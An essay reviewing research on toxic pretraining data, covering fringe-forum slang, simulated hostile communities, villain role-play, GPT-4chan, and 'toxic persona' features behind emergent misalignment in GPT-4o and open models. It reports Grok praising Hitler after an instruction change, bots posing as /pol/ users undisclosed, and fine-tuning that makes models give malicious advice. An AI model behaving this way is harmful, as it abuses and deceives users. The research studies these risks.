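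Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of older pretraining data separately from filtering. They built versions of C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on five tasks with dated examples from news, Twitter and science. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data, with a range of 0.23 to 0.73. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test data did not remove the loss. The effect was much weaker in a model with 20 million parameters, which suggests larger models are more sensitive to the age of their data.

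At that rate, scores would fall by about two points over five years. None of the five tasks used text from a fringe forum, and the drop could be much larger on an incel board. Most words in a news story keep their meaning from year to year, but the meaning of a forum post may depend entirely on one new term.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at detecting the newer hateful posts. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 76 to 60, although its training data ran to October 2023. The researchers suspect that models rely too heavily on older meanings of words, such as "gammon" meaning ham rather than a political insult.

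Much of that fall probably happened because hateful posts became rarer in the sample, which lowers F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same. One of the tested models never labelled a post as hateful, and its scores imply that the hateful share dropped from about half in 2017 to 29 per cent in 2022. If GPT-4o had kept the error rates implied by its 2017 scores, its F1 would still have dropped to about 64, so changing language can account for only a few points of the fall.

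In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The swap changed the verdicts of six of the 20 models on more than 10 per cent of the sentences, and those of GPT-4o on 9.4 per cent. Unfamiliar wording can therefore change a model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same.

### Threads and user histories

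A corpus can contain a lot of hostile text and still be a poor record of how people radicalise. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched 200,000 random documents from Dolma for extremist speech. Language models picked out candidates, a second model checked them, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, read 30. She classed ten as extremist and six as hate speech. The researchers estimated that at least one document in 2,000 contains such material, or about 2.5 million documents in the whole corpus, but they caution that the true number could be ten times smaller.

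Dolma's filters evidently left in a good deal of extremist text, including one long account of a person's radicalisation. But a few of the 30 documents were conversations with no breaks between the posts, so they looked like the work of one author. A model trained on such a page is unlikely to learn who persuaded whom. Dolma's Reddit comments are instead split up, with each comment stored as a separate document. Relaxing a toxicity filter would not restore the breaks between posts or reconnect the comments.

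Some people describe their whole radicalisation in a single post. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (2026) analyses 60 Incels.is posts, with their replies, about how members came to believe that inherited looks decide a man's romantic success. These accounts preserve the order of events, although members wrote them in hindsight and in the forum's own terms. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) provides an outside view, using GPT-4o-mini to label themes in posts by people whose family members had embraced the QAnon conspiracy theory. Relatives' posts would probably pass a toxicity filter more often than the extremists' own.

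A search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found none that gave whole threads or user histories to models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Lahnala and colleagues used a single embedding model, and Bertani and colleagues fed their classifiers scores and counts instead of posts. The claim that filtering makes models worse at following radicalisation is therefore untested. Researchers could test it by giving the same dated histories, once in order and once shuffled, to two models that differed only in whether their training text was filtered. Comparing the ordered and shuffled results would show whether either model was using the sequence.

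## Role-play and simulation of hostile communities

Fiction writers want models that can portray hostile people convincingly, and so do researchers, who can use simulated abuse to test moderation without waiting for real abuse. For *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), researchers had language models pose as Reddit users and write 3,000 harmful comments each to test detection software. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated social network whose toxic users face personalised interventions or bans. Each simulation has parallel versions with different moderation policies, which allows a comparison that a real platform could not make with the same people.

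New moderators could also practise on simulated threads, where a wrong decision harms nobody. For social scientists, simulation is also cheaper. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) estimate in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* that their 1,800 artificial discussions would have cost $16,758 with human participants, compared with about $10 using small models on one computer. All these uses require the simulated people to resemble real ones. For example, a detector tested only on crude insults could score well and still miss "going ER".

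### Heroes and villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that tests hostile role-play with 800 fictional characters in 325 scenes. The characters are divided equally into four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is a paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king in *Game of Thrones*, is a villain. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and sets the scene.

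Average role-play scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble portraying selfishness even without malice. Letting the models reason before they answered did not help.

Another language model does the scoring. It lists every point at which the performance contradicts the character's traits and rates each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is then

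*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D_m* + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of the ratings, *D_m* is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A villain who speaks six times and slips out of character twice, with ratings of 3 and 2, gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

By this formula, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is little more than one extra point of severity per character. It also equals the bonus for about four turns of dialogue, so a model that wrote fewer turns for villains would score lower on them even if it made no more mistakes. Another weakness is that the main results rest entirely on judge models trained to be kind and honest, which may be poor at recognizing how a manipulator talks.

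Yi and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a scene from a fantasy series in which the scheming queen Maeve tries to seduce her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the characters' cunning with open anger, writing a shouting match with insults, threats and shoving. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's.

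Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because developers train models to avoid deceit and manipulation. Their figures only partly support this. Negative traits received a larger average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but among the villains, "loyal" (3.74) and "ambitious" (3.51) received larger penalties than "manipulative" (3.39) and "cruel" (3.33). The researchers also point to the low ranking of the Claude models, which are known for strict safety training, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lower.

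Missing training text probably didn't cause these failures. Famous novels, and reviews and summaries that discuss their villains, would mostly pass a toxicity filter, and the prompt also described each character. An incel character is harder to portray from a prompt, because a short profile can't include a whole forum's slang. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the current best models.

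### A simulated Voat forum

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology board of Voat, a Reddit-like site whose users leaned towards the far right, and compared the simulated users with the real community. Ordinary assistants tend to be polite and agreeable, so the team chose Dolphin Mistral 24B, an "uncensored" model.

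Each simulated user had an age, an education level, a few interests, one of four right-leaning outlooks and a toxicity setting. The toxicity setting was "moderately" for 5 per cent of users and some form of "no" for the rest. Users could read, search, post, comment or share one of 1,000 links taken from the real board. They had no memory of earlier conversations and saw at most three previous items in a thread. The team ran the forum 30 times, each for 30 simulated days, and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat.

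The simulation had about the right number of users and threads. Its average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.143, compared with 0.119 on the real board. But simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 against 0.031), while simulated comments were about 15 per cent less toxic. Voat's users typically opened threads mildly and became hostile in the replies. Anyone who tested a moderation rule on the simulation would therefore find too much of the abuse in opening posts and too little in replies.

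Much of the hostility came from the character descriptions. In a separate, shorter test, neutral descriptions cut average toxicity by 47 per cent, whereas removing only the political details changed little. The model was partly following instructions to be unpleasant, and the team had not calibrated those instructions to Voat's actual users.

The simulated board also lacked Voat's dominant regulars. On Voat, the most active 1 per cent of users typically started 30 per cent of the threads, compared with 5 per cent in the simulation. Repeat exchanges between the same two users were also rarer in the simulation. This matters for portraying a subculture because regulars who know one another are the most likely to develop and maintain its slang and running jokes.

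### Polite models and scripted trolls

Tsirmpas and colleagues tested ordinary assistants, using six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, in group discussions that began with comments from real arguments. They gave each participant a 30 per cent chance of being a troll, with instructions to provoke the others. The trolls became abusive, though their speech was sometimes stereotyped and unsubtle.

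The other participants mostly ignored the trolls. Hostility spread, and grew with the number of trolls, only when the researchers also told all participants to react to toxic posts. That second instruction raised toxicity even in discussions without a troll, and for four of the six models it made the variety of comments less like that of human discussions. Even with both instructions, only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model clearly became more toxic as a discussion went on.

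The models also replied too often. When given the choice between replying and staying silent, they replied 97.3 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for people, because they leave no trace when they decide not to post, but many members of real forums read far more than they write.

### Vocabulary or caricature

Neither simulation tested whether the hostile users sounded like members of a particular community. Tomašević and colleagues report that 99.6 per cent of the simulated topics resembled a real Voat topic, but they had supplied the users' interests and the links. Individual comments were less convincing, and even in the closest run they formed tight clusters around the edges of the much broader range of real comments. The comparison measured similarity of meaning, which can be high even if a writer never uses the board's slang.

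*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering the question with a study of ordinary partisans. It simulated 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models replied to the posts these people had answered. In one version, the models received only the user's political leaning; in the other, they received the user's profile and 30 of their tweets.

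Showing the models tweets made the simulated users more consistent but also more extreme. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their politics about 45 per cent of the time without the tweets and 95 per cent with them. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent. Most models tended to write replies that were more toxic than the typical tweet they had been shown. About 5 per cent of the real users' replies were toxic, and Google's models produced more toxic replies than those users did when given the tweets.

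The models also exaggerated vocabulary. Fewer than 4 per cent of the real tweets contained a hashtag, compared with about half of Mistral's. In DeepSeek's tweets, obvious slogans such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often as in real tweets, while more specific ones, such as #kamalaistheproblem and #oldmantrump, appeared slightly less often.

A simulated incel could fail in the same way by putting "foid" and "cope" into every sentence. Word counts would reveal this overuse, since "foids" ranked only 329th in the real comments that Gothard and colleagues counted. A simulated forum where it ranked 20th would be a caricature. A forum's reasoning is harder to measure. A simulated believer in the "blackpill", the creed that looks decide everything, might use the right words but still advise a newcomer to be more confident. A specialist would notice the contradiction, but a toxicity classifier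 would not. None of the simulation studies here included such a check on a fringe forum.

### Hostility without a request for it

A model that plays villains poorly can still produce hostile text. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues analysed more than half a million outputs and found that telling ChatGPT to speak as a particular person, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, made it more toxic, by up to six times for some personas. That model is long out of date, but some newer ones show the same effect. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that dictator personas sharply increased toxicity in Qwen and DeepSeek models, though they barely affected Tencent's Hunyuan.

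Those researchers assigned the personas themselves, whereas Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, studied how Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to people in public on X. They collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09 per cent) as toxic, and three people read all 366 to see what had led to them.

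Some users asked Grok to play a character. One, for example, requested a translation full of curses in the style of Snoop Dogg. Others swore at Grok, and it answered in the same tone. When one user called it a slur, Grok gave a profane but accurate explanation of why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. These replies were hostile in style but did not reflect any subculture. The classifier found obscenities and insults but no threats or attacks on anyone's identity.

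The missing identity attacks point to a gap in the data, because the collection period includes 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". It also used the phrase "every damn time", which antisemites use to draw attention to Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and later blamed a change to the software around the model. It said that for about 16 hours Grok had been running with outdated instructions to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, so the true rate of toxic replies is probably higher than 0.09 per cent. A classifier built to detect open abuse could also miss a phrase like "every damn time".

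The July posts show that Grok, a commercial chatbot, could use a dogwhistle in its hateful sense after post-training. It may have learned the phrase in pretraining or copied it from the users it was replying to, but the posts don't show which.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Post-training could explain most of the weaknesses described so far. The villains, the partisans and the polite discussion groups all came from assistants that developers had trained to be helpful and agreeable. Comparing such an assistant with its base model helps to separate the effect of post-training from that of gaps in the training text. Both models learned from the same corpus, so a toxicity filter applied to that corpus can't account for any difference between them.

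*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with seven pairs of open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model continued real conversations, including 1,024 from Reddit, as one of the people in them. The team used MAUVE to compare the results with what people had written. This score approaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically hard to tell apart, and falls if a model writes things people rarely write or leaves out things they often write.

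On Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while their post-trained versions scored substantially lower. The post-trained models also kept producing similar replies and gave too little probability to human replies, which were much more varied. Only the post-trained models received an instruction to simulate a user, so the comparison reflects how people normally use each kind of model as well as the effect of the training.

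One of the team's examples suggests where caricature comes from. A simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of Covid. When the other speaker asked how he was, the real person and the base model each said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was fine and immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across these travel conversations, post-trained models put three to seven times as many wishes into each message as people or base models did. An assistant that treats a character description as a list of instructions would probably recite all of an incel's beliefs in the first post.

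Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, that base models sounded more human in replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics board. They trained a classifier to tell each model's replies from real ones, where 50 per cent accuracy would mean perfect imitation. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. Giving the models ten of the user's own replies and some related older posts made their replies harder to detect. Including the description made little difference, and a 70-billion-parameter model was no more convincing than small ones.

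Even with this help, the classifier usually identified the base models' replies 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Post-training therefore can't be the only reason that simulated users sound artificial. Toxicity was among the features that best separated the models' replies from human ones, and on X and Reddit it became more important as the models improved in other ways. The ranking of features doesn't show whether the models were too hostile or too mild. The study's comparison is also less exact than that of Kang and colleagues, because only one of its base models, Llama 3.1 8B, was tested alongside a directly matching post-trained version.

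The model in the Voat simulation had far fewer safety restrictions than an ordinary assistant, yet its comments were still milder than real ones. Removing refusals was evidently not enough to reproduce the forum's toxicity. A gap in the model's knowledge may explain this, but its lack of memory and the mild toxicity settings of most simulated users may explain it equally well. Tomašević and colleagues suggest running the same simulated forum with uncensored and ordinary models, which would show how much difference safety training makes.

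Later stages of post-training may matter less than the first. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play pairs such as a head teacher and a teacher. Rank had mostly similar effects on speech and persuasion whether post-training used only sample answers or added preference training. The researchers did not test a base model, so they could not measure what the first stage, training on sample answers, had changed.

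For people who need a working simulation now, Kang and colleagues propose having a base model write several replies and a post-trained model choose one without editing it. This method kept nearly all the base model's variety. They note that base models can produce harmful text, which they consider useful for testing moderation realistically. Another option is to fine-tune a model on a community's own posts. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models wrote replies closer to human ones than prompted models did, although Pagan and colleagues got mixed results from fine-tuning. An extreme example is GPT-4chan, which one developer fine-tuned on /pol/. The next section covers GPT-4chan and the internal features that researchers have linked to hostile personas.

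None of the comparisons of base and post-trained models used a fringe forum, where a filter is most likely to have removed the relevant text. A high score on ordinary Reddit conversations is weak evidence of how well a base model would imitate Incels.is. Researchers could test imitation of a fringe forum directly with the Harvard models trained with and without 4chan text. They could have each base model continue new /pol/ threads, repeat the task after identical post-training, and ask specialists to judge the slang and reasoning without knowing which model wrote each continuation. The cause would be the missing text if the base model trained without 4chan did worse, and post-training if both base models did well but both assistants did badly. However, these models have only about a billion parameters and might write too poorly for specialists to see the difference.

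## Evidence on the harms of training on toxic text

Text that helps a model recognise or portray hostile people can also make it abusive towards users who don't want that. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard early measurement of this risk, and both Longpre and colleagues and the Harvard team later used its prompts on their own models.

### Toxic output from harmless prompts

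Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from OpenWebText for toxicity with Perspective and chose 25,000 from each quarter of its scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. They counted the prompts that scored below 0.5, about 77,000, as harmless. Four base models then continued each prompt 25 times, with at most 20 tokens per continuation. One of them, CTRL, accepts a marker that sets the kind of text to write, and the team tried it with markers for web pages and for Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

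| Model | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90 | 60 |
| GPT-2 | 88 | 48 |
| GPT-3 | 87 | 50 |
| CTRL, web pages | 85 | 50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 82 | 44 |

These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48 per cent would mean that about 2.6 per cent of single continuations were toxic. The risk varies between prompts, so the true average is probably somewhat higher. The harmless prompts were also unusual. Half of the original sentences scored as toxic overall, so more than a third of the harmless prompts were the openings of such sentences. Even so, few people would keep using a writing tool that produced abuse in one of every 40 suggestions.

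The Wikipedia row reports results for the same CTRL model with a different marker. That model had also learned from web pages, although the paper describes this version as trained only on Wikipedia. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can pick up abuse from an encyclopedia alone.

To see where the abuse came from, the team examined GPT-2's training corpus. Perspective scored 4.3 per cent of the documents at 0.5 or more, although OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive subreddits. At least 40,000 documents were pages shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 were pages shared on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned. Because these documents were the linked pages and not the members' own posts, GPT-2 could learn hostility from what such communities shared but little about how their members talked to each other.

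Later training reduced toxicity but did not eliminate it. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 48 to 23 per cent for harmless prompts and from 88 to 59 per cent for toxic ones. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier lowered these figures slightly further, to 17 and 49 per cent. Blocking a list of words barely helped. For 327 prompts, every model, including the detoxified versions of GPT-2, wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. The researchers suggest that models may memorise toxic text, or that toxic examples may affect models more strongly and be harder to unlearn, but they did not test either idea.

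All these models predate modern post-training, so we can infer little about current chatbots from their rates of abuse. The finding of lasting importance is that attempts to suppress abuse after pretraining did not fully work. This supports Gehman and colleagues' recommendation that developers choose pretraining text carefully, though they also warn that filtering with Perspective could remove writing by African Americans.

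### GPT-4chan

Two years later, Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber who explains machine learning, deliberately made an abusive model. He fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 134.5 million of them according to Mellor (2022). He called the result GPT-4chan and connected it to accounts on /pol/ without telling anyone there. According to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, ten bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours, by Kilcher's estimate more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. They wrote about 30,000 in all.

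The board's users needed a few days to work out what was happening. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes them trying to tell the bots from government agents, whom they constantly suspect of infiltrating the board. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that the large number of posts exposed the bots. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model to imitate the board well enough to pass for a while. However, /pol/ is an easy test because its posts are short and its users are used to strange behaviour.

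Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site disabled access. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Others argued that hateful posts do cumulative damage to the people who read them, whether a person or a model wrote them. On the model's Hugging Face discussion page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. The Gradient answered that a ready-made model saves a would-be harasser several difficult steps, and that Kilcher could have given it only to researchers who asked. Hundreds of AI researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment, though they accepted that there could be a reasonable case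 for training a model on toxic speech in order to detect it.

Kilcher defended the model partly on its merits. The model card, *GPT-4chan* by ykilcher, reports that GPT-4chan significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions used for the comparison, as The Gradient points out. Fine-tuning probably made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, which raises a score that starts below chance. Training on random strings of characters might have raised the score even more.

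The model card also makes a more useful claim that has received less attention. It suggests detecting toxicity by comparing a text's probability under GPT-4chan with its probability under the original GPT-J, since a post that is likely only under GPT-4chan probably resembles /pol/. The card mentions promising initial results but gives no figures.

GPT-4chan is strong evidence that a model trained heavily on toxic forum text can flood a forum with abuse, but it is weaker evidence for filtering. GPT-J's developers had pretrained it on the Pile, whose compilers left out some sources as too toxic, and one person then fine-tuned it on a public archive of such text. A filter can reduce accidental abuse in a developer's own product, but it gives little protection once people can download the model and fine-tune it.

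### Personal data and the people who read the text

Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores also contained high amounts of personal data, such as names, addresses and emails. A model that memorises such details could repeat them to strangers. For example, a thread on /pol/, whose users organise abuse on other websites, might name a target and give an address.

The measurement is less alarming than it sounds, however. Among the Pile's sources, books had both the highest toxicity and the most personal data, and software that counts names would probably count those of characters in novels as personal data. Low-quality documents contained about as much personal data as toxic ones. Longpre and colleagues give no separate figure for fringe forums. A toxicity filter is also a poor way to remove personal data, since it would miss an address posted in polite language.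 Developers can remove personal data directly, as Reflection AI reports doing, and keep the rest of the page.

Keeping hostile text also burdens the people who read samples of it to find out what a corpus contains, and those who read what the model writes after training on it. The experts who judged the word lists for *IYKYK*, for example, worked through forum posts for thousands of words. Researchers who run training experiments don't measure the effect on annotators, so this burden does not appear in their results. Filtering also requires people to read and label abusive examples to train a toxicity classifier. But a developer can reuse a finished classifier, whereas keeping raw forum text means checking what each new model has learned from it.

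### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text. Research at OpenAI suggests that an assistant can keep a representation of malicious characters that ordinary use rarely brings out. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as code with security holes or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It also occurred in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

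To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base model processing pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They then used steering to find which ten of the 1,000 features with the largest increases most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

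The team named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their bad behaviour. Changes in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the team examined. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, before the team's ordinary tests detected any misalignment.

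This result is serious evidence in favor of filtering. If pretraining gives a model a villainous persona that a few thousand careless examples can bring out, then post-training has only hidden the problem. A model that had never learned the persona might have nothing to amplify. On the other hand, fewer than 200 examples of secure code reversed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The feature also gave the researchers an early warning, which they could not have had if the model had no representation of the persona.

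### Whether the persona comes from toxic text

OpenAI's researchers looked for the documents that most strongly activated the persona feature and found mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. One published example reports captured airmen joking about shooting at houses during the Second World War. Another is a news story about an Australian award for sexist remarks. These examples show what the feature responds to, but the researchers did not remove such documents and retrain the model, so they could not establish which pretraining text the model needed to learn it.

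Neither example reads like a post from a fringe forum, perhaps partly because the researchers searched GPT-2's training corpus, which would contain few forum threads. Still, both documents quote ugly talk for a general audience. If such text is enough to teach the persona, a model could still learn it after a developer deleted every incel thread from the training data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. The team then ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's training corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly they activated 23 such features.

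The top documents were mostly blogs, opinion posts on politics or morals, and fan pages about fictional characters. Many described villains, manipulation or domination, and some were first-person accounts of abuse. Features linked to sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any subject. To keep a model from learning these personas, a developer might therefore have to remove much fiction, satire and testimony by victims, far more than a filter aimed at fringe forums would catch.

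That conclusion has limits. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used the Olmo corpus as a stand-in. Olmo 3's developers had already removed some sites and low-quality pages, and because topics are evenly represented, the data don't show how common each kind of page is on the web. The share of the personas that comes from raw forum text is still unknown. Vetter and colleagues call targeted filtering promising but say they lacked the computing budget for a direct test, which would involve removing or adding such documents in pretraining.

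They tested whether the documents could cause misalignment in fine-tuning. They turned 1,000 documents for each of three features into answers to invented questions, keeping the human author's content and tone. In the run with the highest rate of misalignment, 4.6 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned and about a third were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the highest rate rose to 10.4 per cent, with far less incoherence. Model-written pairs based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent in the matching run. The villainous content therefore mattered, but the human-written text did not reliably produce misalignment. Wang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on human-written data barely activated the toxic persona.

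### Knowledge that filtering removes for good

The best evidence that filtering can have a lasting effect concerns biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. It used expert-written questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. The stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a technical blocklist, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

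When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests showed no clear loss. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge even when the team fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. One of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly lost its effect even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

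Anthropic obtained a smaller effect with a more cautious filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal amounts of data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so filtering cut accuracy above chance by a third. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, harmless science, code or prose. How much knowledge a filter removes evidently depends on how much related text the developer is willing to lose.

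These results seem to conflict with the Harvard finding that adding 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) and found that those trained on text filtered for harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They offer a speculative explanation that reconciles the findings by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise facts about a virus appear in only a small number of documents, but a model can pick up rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, from many kinds of text because neither requires precise facts. Filtering might therefore remove knowledge durably but not propensities.

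Their claim is about durability. Toxicity filters clearly reduced toxic output in the pretraining experiments, but a lower rate of abuse under ordinary prompts doesn't show that the tendency is gone or that later training could not bring it back.

### Slang between knowledge and propensity

The distinction between knowledge and propensity suggests that a toxicity filter could remove a model's useful understanding of fringe forums and leave much of its tendency to be abusive. Slang seems to be knowledge, because a model must learn from particular documents that "foid" means a woman or that "ER" refers to Elliot Rodger, and few documents outside the forums use the words that way. Abuse seems to be a propensity, since it also appears in novels, political blogs and quarrels under news stories. This is an inference from research on biology, and no experiment has tested it on slang.

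In the C4 experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filtering threshold reduced toxic output about ten times as much as it reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity. If that ability measured everything a model understands about hostile communities, the filter would have removed far more of the tendency to produce toxic text than of the understanding. But a model can flag an insult without knowing any slang, so the loss of vocabulary could be larger than the loss of toxicity identification.

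The comparison with biology also fails because the filters choose text differently. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents by subject, including dry academic articles as well as laboratory manuals. A toxicity filter selects by tone, so it would delete a thread in which incels insult women but often keep an encyclopedia article on incels, along with its definitions. Even Anthropic's weapons filter, which targeted a subject, left most of the measured knowledge in place. A filter that doesn't target slang should leave more ways to learn it, unless it deletes every page that quotes a slur, as C4's word list does.

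Tests of trained models give some support to the idea that outsiders' writing makes up for the filtered-out forum text, since GPT-3 did better on widely reported political dogwhistles than on online ones. But these tests don't show where a model learned a term's meaning, and no known study has run the experiment that Mendelsohn and colleagues proposed to find out.

Evidence that context restores meaning is stronger. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage chosen to contain each answer. The filtered models then did well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read. Llama 3.3 also defined far more incel slang when its prompt included forum posts. Forum posts are harder to use than the biology passages, because they often only imply what a word means.

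This ability to use supplied text weakens filtering as a defence against weapons misuse, but it could be useful for slang. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive biology out of a model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. A platform could similarly give its moderators' model a current glossary of forum language and sample threads, but withhold them from the public chatbot.

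## Experiments with alternatives to deletion

Instead of deleting hostile text or training on it unchanged, researchers have put warning labels in front of it, rewritten it, or left it in place while changing what the model learns from particular words. Only one of the experiments below tested a model on material from a fringe forum, and its questions covered facts about the world, not slang. The others measured toxic output, the ability to identify toxicity, compliance with harmful requests, or knowledge of an unrelated subject.

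### Labels in the training text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested two kinds of toxicity label at NVIDIA. They cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. Their MEDA method put "toxicity: 0.5" before nine in ten of the samples that scored 0.5 or more, and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those that scored below 0.1. Their INST method used a sentence as the label, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The model learned to predict all of the text, including the abuse.

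A user puts the non-toxic label before the prompt to get polite output. On the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, this cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 54 per cent with MEDA and 61 per cent with INST. A filter that replaced toxic samples with clean ones cut it by 17 per cent. But without the label in the prompt, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. The models had learned to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text and could still produce both. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that the toxic label would produce toxic text on request. That is a risk in a public chatbot, but it might be useful to a novelist or someone who trains moderators.

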